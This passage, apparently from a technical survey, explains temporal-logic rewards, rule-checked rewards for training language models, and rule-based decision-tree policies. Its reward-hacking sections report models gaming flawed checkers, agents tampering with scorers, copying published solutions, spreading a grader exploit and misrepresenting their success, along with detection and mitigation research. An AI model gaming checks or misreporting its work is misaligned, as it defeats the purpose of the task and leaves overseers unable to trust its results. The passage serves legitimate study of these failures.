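An LTL formula is simply true or false of a run. A robot that clears every plant by a metre satisfies G ¬`plant` no better than one that clears them by a millimetre, and a learner that keeps failing gets no hint of how close it came. *Signal temporal logic*, or STL, works with measured quantities instead. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, and its time operators carry time limits. For example, the robot might have to stay more than 0.5 metres from every plant during steps 0 to 4 and come within 0.2 metres of the office at some point in that time:

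G₀₋₄(plant distance > 0.5) ∧ F₀₋₄(office distance < 0.2)

Every STL formula has a numerical degree of satisfaction on a given run, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For a basic statement, this degree is the margin by which the measurement clears the threshold. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

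| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest plant (m) | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Distance to office (m) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

In this run, the robot is closest to a plant at step 2, where the margin is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Its best margin for the office is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, at step 4. The degree of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.1. If the robot had passed 0.4 metres from the plant at step 2, the degree would have been −0.1.

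If this number is used as the reward at the end of a run, the learner receives a higher reward for missing by 10 centimetres than for missing by 40. Alur and colleagues cite a translation of this kind that evaluates the formula over a fixed number of steps. Such formulas are finitary, so they are learnable according to the theorem by Yang and colleagues.

The reward can still favour the wrong policy. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula by 0.1. In four runs out of five, another stops exactly at the office and satisfies the formula by 0.2, the most it allows, but in the fifth it passes too close to a plant and violates the formula by 0.1. The second policy has the higher average, 0.14, despite these violations. The designer also has to choose scales when a formula compares quantities such as distance and speed, because which is smaller depends on the units.

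### Agents that follow formulas they have not seen

Many of the methods described so far train a new policy for each formula. Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL trains one policy that can follow formulas it has never seen. DeepLTL treats every route through an automaton as a list of things to reach and things to avoid. For the office task, the list is to reach `coffee` while avoiding `plant`, then reach `office` while avoiding `plant`, then keep avoiding `plant`.

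The agent trains on random lists of this kind, short ones first, and never sees a formula. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a list and −1 for touching something it should avoid. A neural network encodes the list as an input to the policy. Training also produces a *value function*, which estimates how well the policy will do on a given list from a given position. At test time, software converts the new formula into an automaton and searches it for every route that leads to a cycle through an accepting state. The agent follows the route with the highest estimated value and chooses again whenever the automaton's state changes. If the task is to reach a green or a yellow zone without ever entering a blue one, and blue zones surround the green one, the agent can head for yellow.

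Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on 16 complex formulas in three simulated environments: a grid of letters, a robot driving among coloured zones, and a plane with overlapping regions. DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, depending on the formula. LTL2Action, an earlier system that reads the formula's structure directly, succeeded in 7% to 100%. Another, GCRL-LTL, which handles one subtask at a time, succeeded in 0% to 100%, and in the coloured zones it usually needed about 50% more steps than DeepLTL. Jackermeier and Abate chose to discount every step, knowing that this gave up some probability of success for speed.

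DeepLTL gets worse when the lists are longer than those it trained on. GenZ-LTL, from *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by showing the policy only the next item. It also treats avoidance as a constraint that takes priority over progress, instead of a penalty that progress can outweigh. Where the sensors allow it, the system merges all their readings into two, one for what to reach and one for what to avoid, so the policy does not have to learn each colour separately. If a subgoal takes too long, the system tries another.

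On four long formulas in the coloured zones, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of runs on average, against 87% for DeepLTL. The difference in safety was larger on endless tasks in the same environment, where the agents had to keep visiting some zones, or stay in one, while always avoiding others. GenZ-LTL entered a forbidden zone in 3% to 7% of runs, and DeepLTL in 13% to 39%. The hard constraint that Guo and colleagues describe applies only to the training objective, so the trained network can still enter a forbidden zone.

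As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that works on one subgoal at a time may complete the first step in a way that makes a later one impossible. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, built an environment to test this, in which all the green zones disappear when the robot first enters a purple zone. Their system, StructLTL, looks ahead along the whole list of steps, as DeepLTL does, but gives more weight to the nearer ones. It also describes each step more compactly. If any of four combinations of predicates would complete a step, DeepLTL lists all four, whereas StructLTL reduces them to a short formula such as a ∧ ¬c. The policy can then apply what it has learned about a and c to combinations it has not encountered.

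A second new environment is a warehouse with crates and vases. It has many such combinations because the robot can be in region A while carrying both a crate and a vase. The table gives the range of success rates across the formulas in each group.

| Tasks | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones where an early move can block a later one | 78–89% | 49–65% | 92–94% |
| Warehouse, complex combinations | 52–67% | 6–78% | 84–97% |
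| Warehouse, three conditions at once after training on at most two | 4–78% | 45–77% | 77–97% |

GenZ-LTL's merged sensor readings do not work in the warehouse, so Jackermeier and colleagues ran it there without them. In the coloured zones, where the merged readings do work, GenZ-LTL matched StructLTL's success rates on tasks that needed no foresight and finished them in fewer steps. Looking ahead therefore helps mainly when early choices limit later ones. A designer can't always tell from the formula whether they will, since "reach purple, then green", for example, doesn't indicate that the green zones are about to disappear.

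## Rule-checked rewards in the training of language models

Developers of language models also write rewards as rules, usually much simpler than temporal-logic formulas. For a maths problem, a program compares the model's answer with the known answer and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In *What is RLVR?*, Kyars calls this *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) and also applies the term to rewards from running code and checking formal proofs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most openly available reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, now rely on RLVR.

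The policy here is the language model itself. It observes the question and the text written so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The reward usually arrives only when the response is complete, so there is no need for a reward machine to track progress. Four kinds of check are common:

- An exact-match checker extracts the final answer, tidies its notation and compares it with a reference answer.
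- Unit tests run a program that the model wrote on inputs whose correct outputs are known.
- A proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, tests every step of a formal proof.
- A format rule tests the layout of the response, for example whether the final answer is in a box.

### One training step on a maths problem

Suppose the question is how many ways three people can sit in a row of four chairs. The reference answer is 24. The model writes eight responses, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Three end in 24 and five in other numbers, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

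A widely used algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* or GRPO, turns each reward rᵢ into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the three correct responses more likely and the five wrong ones less likely. It also limits how much one step can change these probabilities, and it penalises the model for diverging from an earlier copy of itself.

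The size of the advantages depends on how many of the eight responses the checker accepts.

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success on a hard problem has a large effect, while the model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. The algorithm also treats each response as a whole, so if the model reached the correct answer of 24 through two mistakes that cancelled out, the algorithm reinforces those mistakes along with the rest of the response.

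Now suppose one of the three correct responses ends in "24 ways" and the checker rejects it because of the extra word. The two accepted responses have advantages of 1.73, and the rejected one's advantage drops from 1.29 to −0.58, so training makes that correct response less likely.

### DeepSeek-R1's rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised this kind of training with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's first model, R1-Zero, learned from two rules with equal weight. The accuracy rule compared the final answer with a reference answer or ran the model's code against test cases. The format rule required the model to put its reasoning between two tags. In each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions.

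For reasoning tasks, the researchers decided against a learned reward model, which is a second neural network trained to predict how good a response is. They had observed that in large-scale training these models are prone to *reward hacking*, where the policy scores highly without doing what the designers intended. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

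During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But neither rule measured readability, and R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the next model, R1, the researchers added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

The researchers also trained R1 on requests that have no reference answer, such as writing tasks. For these, they used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They used these models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

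### Rules that a language model judges

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier OpenAI method for rewarding qualities that an equality test can't check, such as whether a refusal is polite. Until then, developers usually had people rate responses and trained a reward model on the ratings, but the raters could misread what the designers wanted. Some preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

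Mu and colleagues broke the desired behaviour down into *propositions*, which are predicates about a response. In a simplified example, three propositions are enough to rank responses to a request that the model should refuse:

- ideal: `refuses` ∧ ¬`judgmental` ∧ ¬`complies`
- less good: `refuses` ∧ `judgmental` ∧ ¬`complies`
- unacceptable: `complies`

Another language model, the *grader*, acts as the labelling function and returns a probability for each proposition. The method multiplies these probabilities where ordinary logic would use "and". If the grader gives 0.95 for `refuses`, 0.2 for `judgmental` and 0.05 for `complies`, the "ideal" class gets 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.72, "less good" gets 0.18 and "unacceptable" gets 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05.

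The total reward is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, plus a weighted sum of the probabilities of the propositions and classes. A fitting program chooses the weights so that a better-ranked response scores at least 1 higher than a worse one. For example, if the helpfulness model scores a preachy refusal at 2.0 and a polite one at 1.5, a weight of −1.5 on `judgmental` lowers the preachy one to 0.5, which is 1 below the polite one. There are about 20 weights for each type of response, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

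The logic in this method consists of the propositions and the ranking, both of which people wrote and anyone can read. The grader's verdicts and the helpfulness score are learned judgements. The weights are also fitted to data, but there are few enough to inspect.

Mu and colleagues compared three large models in a blind evaluation by members of their own team.

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
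|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules and grader | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules produced the best balance between safety and answering harmless requests, and tuning the grader's instructions took only 518 human-labelled responses. Human ratings made the model slightly safer but much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The method depends heavily on the grader model. The largest grader model judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, but the smallest judged only 43.8% correctly, worse than a coin toss. With smaller graders, the trained model refused more harmless requests, even though the written rules were the same.

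Later work has tried to make the grader more reliable. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) found that ratings became unreliable when a rule had nothing to do with the conversation, such as a rule about animal protection applied to a question about cybercrime. It instead scored each response by the grader's probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no", which is close to zero when the grader gives little weight to either. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gave the grader written guidelines for scoring both the reasoning and the answer, which brought the grader's scores closer to those of human annotators.

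### Correct answers rejected and wrong ones accepted

Rule-based checkers, which use no learned judgement, also make mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that they handle differences in units poorly and can reject correct answers because of how they are expressed. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a strict checker that rejected f(x) = 2x because the model had put it in a box, while three other checkers accepted it. According to Gupta and Joshi, when rule-based checkers accept a maths answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, that share falls to between 35% and 58%.

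Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these errors without anyone judging the answers. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection had to be a mistake. She also made some of them wrong, for example by adding 1. She ran four common checkers on the results, producing 307,420 verdicts.

The best checker accepted 95.2% of the equivalent answers and the worst accepted 53.8%. The two worst were different settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on about half of the answers. In the library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation rather than difficult mathematics. Models do not produce all these variations equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for actual training runs.

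Three of the checkers rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth allowed a relative error of 0.0001, which equals an error of 1 when the correct answer is 10,000. It therefore rejected off-by-one answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more.

Unit tests are more likely to accept wrong answers, because a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Rajan on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. For 28.5% of the sampled problems, an automated attacker found an incorrect solution that passed the tests. Having a language model write extra tests did not easily solve the problem, because 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution.

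A proof checker is much stricter, but it verifies only that a proof matches its formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof can solve the wrong problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of formal problems and reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

Replacing the rules with a language model as judge can lead to wrong answers being accepted. In a comparison by Cai and colleagues, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct maths answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some judges accept a response containing only a single punctuation mark.

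### Which errors do the most damage

Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

In Cai and colleagues' comparison, J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.90 for the rules and 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50 for the language model. In theory, if the errors are random, the speed of learning is roughly proportional to J. Learning stops when J is zero and goes in the wrong direction when J is negative.

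Experiments partly support this. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduces J to 0.2. One model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was higher, at 0.4, so random errors aren't always harmless.

Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any response containing a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its true accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The advantages in the earlier table help explain how a model can begin to learn such a trick. If one of eight responses succeeds by using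 the trick and the other seven fail, it gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a real solution would.

Models can also exploit the checkers used for logic puzzles. Helff and colleagues gave models labeled examples and asked for a general rule that explained them. The checker tested only whether the labels came out right, so a model could pass by listing them. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one of the trained models listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

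Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe this problem in general terms in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a substitute reward *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They show that leaving some requirements out of the true reward usually doesn't produce an unhackable substitute.

Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment in which loose unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged. The loose tests exaggerated the model's progress but did not make it worse at programming.

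### Reading the checker and reading the model

An engineer can find the off-by-one error in Xin's fourth checker by reading its tolerance setting and fix it by changing one number. An exact-match checker is an ordinary program, so people can inspect it, test it on thousands of answers without training a model, or prove that it has certain properties. The trained language model is still a neural network, and correcting the checker after training does not change the model's weights.

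Knowing exactly how a checker behaves is not enough to determine what a model has learned from it. Li and colleagues trained models against the same judge with ten different random seeds, and performance collapsed in five of the ten runs. Most of these collapses happened because the model had learned to submit empty responses that the judge accepted.

Even a perfect checker would confirm only the answers it had checked. If a user asks for a formal proof, Lean can check the new proof too, and the user can rely on that result however the model was trained. Most other requests have no such check. The model's written reasoning is easier to read than its weights, but DeepSeek's format rule tests only whether the reasoning is in the right place, not whether it is correct or shows how the network arrived at its answer.

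### Reward hacking in current agents

Inspecting the checker or the weights does not reveal whether a model will cheat, so researchers test trained models on tasks where cheating is possible. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

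The most recent broad comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which TechCrunch covered on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured how often they cheated. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. The table combines figures from both sources.

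| Model | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise, and it shows that a capable model need not cheat often. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

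Models can cheat much more often on harder tasks with tempting shortcuts. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the basic instructions, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Strict warnings reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute also found cheating on cybersecurity tasks in all five models it tested.

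Cheating can also spread between agents. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and others were using it within 27 minutes. In all, 14% cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported the problem.

In everyday use, the rates appear to be lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce cheating. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of loophole and found it harder than expected to get the models to exploit any.

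All these figures depend on detecting the cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several detection methods on programming tasks. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

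Penalising detected cheating during training makes the detector part of the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that the model may then learn to cheat in ways the detector misses. They instead let the model learn from detected cheating, but confine the resulting changes to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these weights also prevented kinds of cheating that the detector had missed, and the models still learned the intended task. They have so far tried this only with small models and simple detectors.

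## Policies made of decision trees and logic rules

When logic is used only in the reward, a neural network still chooses the actions. A *rule-based policy* replaces that network with decision-tree tests or logic rules. Anyone who knows which predicates are true can work out which action the policy will take, or how likely each action is.

### The office robot's policy, written out

Suppose the office is a corridor five squares long and two squares wide. In the lower row, the coffee machine is at the left end, the office is at the right end, and there is a plant in the middle. The upper row is empty. The robot starts in the lower row, just to the right of the plant. Its policy needs five predicates:

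- `has_coffee` is the stored bit that records whether the robot holds coffee.
- `plant_left` and `plant_right` are true when there is a plant on the next square in that direction.
- `above_machine` and `above_office` are true when the robot is in the upper row, directly above the machine or the office.

The policy can be an ordered list of rules. The robot takes the action of the first rule whose conditions hold.

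1. If `has_coffee` and `above_office`, move down.
2. If `has_coffee` and `plant_right`, move up.
3. If `has_coffee`, move right.
4. If `above_machine`, move down.
5. If `plant_left`, move up.
6. Otherwise, move left.

The robot first moves up (rule 5), then left three times, then down to the machine. Once it has the coffee, it moves right, up, right three times and down to the office. The order of the rules matters because if rules 2 and 3 were swapped, the robot would drive into the plant on its way back.

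The same policy as a decision tree is:

```
has_coffee?
  yes: above_office?
         yes: down
         no:  plant_right?
                yes: up
                no:  right
  no:  above_machine?
         yes: down
         no:  plant_left?
                yes: up
                no:  left
```

This tree has 11 *nodes*, of which five are tests and six are *leaves* that hold the actions. The tests divide the possible states into regions, one for each leaf, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in a region. A test can also compare a measurement with a threshold, as in "is the plant less than 0.5 metres away?".

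Both versions also show where the policy fails. If someone puts a second plant in the upper row, rule 5 can send the robot up into the wall.

### Copying a neural network into a tree

Learning such a tree from rewards is difficult. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but a small change to a tree's threshold usually changes no decisions, and a new test at the top can change all of them. *Distillation* avoids this problem by first training a neural network, the *teacher*, with ordinary reinforcement learning, then fitting a tree, the *student*, to copy it. Fitting a tree to labelled examples is much easier, and standard algorithms do it by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates examples with different labels.

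Examples from the teacher's own runs are not enough. If the teacher always stays two squares away from plants, its runs never show how to get away from one. A student that ends up beside a plant after a mistake then has nothing to copy. An algorithm called DAgger therefore collects examples from the student's runs:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the teacher, and after that it is the latest tree.
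2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new tree to all the examples and go back to step 1.

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this ignores the teacher's Q-values, which show how much each mistake would cost. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed a version called VIPER that uses them. It gives each state s the weight

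V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return if the teacher acts from s onwards, and the minimum is the value of the worst action.

Suppose the training examples come from two places. In the lobby, turning right leads to the office by the shortest route, and turning left adds two steps. Beside a plant, turning left is safe and turning right ends the run.

| State | Examples | Teacher's action | Value of that action | Value of the other action | Weight |
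|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 90 | right | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Beside the plant | 10 | left | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

A tree with only one leaf has to take the same action in both places. "Always right" matches the teacher's action in 90 of the 100 examples, so DAgger chooses it and the robot hits the plant. With VIPER's weights, the mistakes of "always right" have a total weight of 10 × 0.90 = 9, while those of "always left" total only 90 × 0.02 = 1.8, so VIPER chooses "always left". In practice, VIPER draws a new set of examples in proportion to the weights, so about 83% of them would come from beside the plant.

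Bastani and colleagues also proved a bound on how much return the student can lose. If a single mistake can lose all later rewards, DAgger's bound grows with the square of the run's length. With the weights, the bound grows only in proportion to the length, if the student is accurate in these critical states. However, the proof requires a kind of loss function that decision trees don't have, so it does not cover VIPER.

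In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. The trees took a few numbers as input, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the screen image. On cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, a tree with a single test was enough. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 and its teacher 4,189, but it took 9,757 nodes to do so.

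Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to produce trees that software could verify, but a tree small enough to verify can still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection. One can always list the tests that led to an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

### Training the tree directly

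Distillation trains one policy and then uses another, whereas a *soft decision tree* can learn from rewards without a teacher. Each node gives every branch a weight instead of choosing one, and the output is a weighted average of all the leaves. Small adjustments to the tree change these weights smoothly, so it can be trained with the same methods as a neural network. But soft trees are hard to read, because every leaf affects every decision and each node usually combines several measurements. Researchers therefore often *harden* the tree after training, so that each node tests one measurement and chooses one branch.

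Hardening can change the policy a great deal. Suppose a soft tree with one node sets the robot's speed from its distance d to a plant, in metres. One leaf means full speed, 1, and the other means stop, 0. The share that goes to "full speed" is

1 / (1 + e^(−5(d − 0.5)))

The robot then travels at 0.62 of full speed when it is 0.6 metres from the plant, and at 0.38 when it is 0.4 metres away. With the hardened tree, the robot drives at full speed at 0.6 metres and stops at 0.4. Nobody trained that policy, and a real robot might not be able to brake in time.

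Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoid this loss with a method called SYMPOL, which uses a hard tree from the start. Suppose a node tests whether d is above 0.5, and d is 0.6. SYMPOL computes 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)) = 0.52 and rounds it to 1, so the state goes entirely down one branch. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would give the learning algorithm no direction in which to move the threshold. SYMPOL therefore ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustment and uses the slope of the smooth function, about 0.25. Each node has a weight for every measurement but tests only the measurement with the largest weight.

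During training, a neural network called the *critic* estimates how much return to expect from each state. The policy, or *actor*, can then learn which actions turned out better than expected. Only the actor has to be readable, because the agent no longer needs the critic after training.

The table gives average scores on three standard control tasks, where higher is better. The distilled trees come from a simplified form of VIPER and are up to eight tests deep.

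| Task | Neural network | Network distilled into a tree | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −150 | −124 | −221 | −57 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 292 for the distilled trees. SYMPOL's trees performed much better than the other hard trees on the pendulum and lunar lander tasks, but still far worse than the neural network on the lander. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships. Trees do better when the inputs are categories, such as "wall" or "lava". In one grid world with lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the neural network 0.760. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a later account of SYMPOL, notes that the method works without changes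 to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

Reading one of these trees revealed a fault that its score did not show. In a grid world where the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal, SYMPOL solved the task consistently, but the tree showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did the neural policies. A new tree, trained with random positions, included tests for the goal and solved the changed versions.

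### Rules with degrees of truth

Logic rules have the same problem as hard trees, since a statement that is either true or false can't be adjusted in small steps. *Differentiable logic* uses truth values from 0 to 1. "a and b" becomes the product ab, and "a or b" can become a + b − ab, which equals 1 if either value is 1.

Suppose the office robot has the rule

`sidestep :- plant(X), close(X)`

and its camera software has found two objects. The first is probably a plant and the second is probably a chair.

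| Object | `plant` | `close` | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The rule applies if either object satisfies it, so its truth value is 0.72 + 0.18 − 0.72 × 0.18 = 0.77.

To learn rules, the system gives each of many candidate rules an adjustable weight. A function called *softmax* makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. Suppose the plant rule has a weight of 0.88, and a second candidate, `sidestep :- door(X)`, has a weight of 0.12 and a truth value of 0.10. The score for sidestepping is then 0.88 × 0.77 + 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.69. If sidestepping works better than expected, training increases this score by raising the weight of the plant rule and lowering that of the door rule. If all goes well, one candidate ends up with nearly all the weight, and a person can read it as an ordinary rule.

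*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* generated candidate rules from templates, which fix details such as how many variables a rule may have. The agent had to stack, unstack and move four labelled blocks. It received as input only which block was on which and which blocks were on top, and it could invent further predicates from these. In the stacking task, it learned in effect to move a single block from the floor onto a column at least two blocks high. The final rule had a weight of 0.903, but it did not cover states where all the blocks were on the floor, so the agent had to move at random at the start.

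The rules transferred well to larger problems. After training to unstack four blocks, the agent scored 0.868 with seven, where the best possible score was 0.880. A small neural network scored slightly higher with four blocks but never succeeded with seven. But on a grid with a cliff and random gusts of wind, the network did better than the rules from all three new starting squares, although it failed on larger grids.

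### Finding candidate rules with a neural teacher

The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so templates become impractical in larger environments. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) avoids listing every rule by putting weights on predicates instead of whole rules. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduces NUDGE, which keeps the weighted rules but uses a trained neural network to find promising ones.

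NUDGE starts with very general rules, such as "jump if there is an enemy". It adds one condition at a time and scores each new rule by how closely its choices match the teacher's on recorded states. Very general rules apply almost everywhere, so the score includes a correction that counts against them. NUDGE keeps the best few rules, extends those in turn, and finally trains the weights on rewards with a neural critic. One rule that it found for a platform game was

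`jump :- closeby(O1, O2), type(O1, agent), type(O2, enemy)`

Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE on three games they designed to require reasoning about objects. NUDGE scored higher than a neural network in one, was more consistent in another, and learned faster in the third. They then changed the games without retraining either agent.

| Change | Neural network | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Five enemies instead of one, in a larger world | −20.88 | 3.60 |
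| Chests in new colours | 0.83 | 5.63 |
| Edible fish marked by colour instead of size | −0.37 | 3.26 |

For the fish game, the NUDGE paper replaced the predicate for "is bigger" with one for "same colour". A neural network does not allow a comparable edit. With rules supplied by an expert, NUDGE scored better than a standard neural agent on one Atari game and about the same on another.

The weights make these policies harder to read than they look. In the game with chests, the agent scored 5.66 with its learned weights but only 0.51, about the same as random play, when every rule had a weight of 1. Many printed rules also have only part of the weight in their slot. The rule for going left to the door has 0.296, so candidates not shown beside it have about 70%. The rules' names can also mislead, because the researchers added them afterwards. In the fish game, `up_to_eat` and `down_to_dodge`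 have the same conditions, including that the other fish is bigger.

### Neural DNF-MT: a network that translates into rules

In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) use a neural network policy whose structure matches a set of logic rules, so they can translate it into a logic program after training. DNF stands for *disjunctive normal form*, an "or" of several "ands". The network's first layer computes the "ands" and the second computes the "ors", with one output for each action.

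Inputs range from −1 for false to 1 for true. With inputs xᵢ and weights wᵢ, the output of a node is

y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), where β = δ(max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|)

The function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. The setting δ makes the node behave like "and" when it is 1 and like "or" when it is −1. For example, if the weight is 6 on `has_coffee` and −6 on `plant_right`, then with δ = 1, β is 6 − 12 = −6.

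| `has_coffee` | `plant_right` | Σ wᵢxᵢ + β | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 | false |
| −1 | −1 | −6 + 6 − 6 = −6 | false |
| −1 | 1 | −6 − 6 − 6 = −18 | false |

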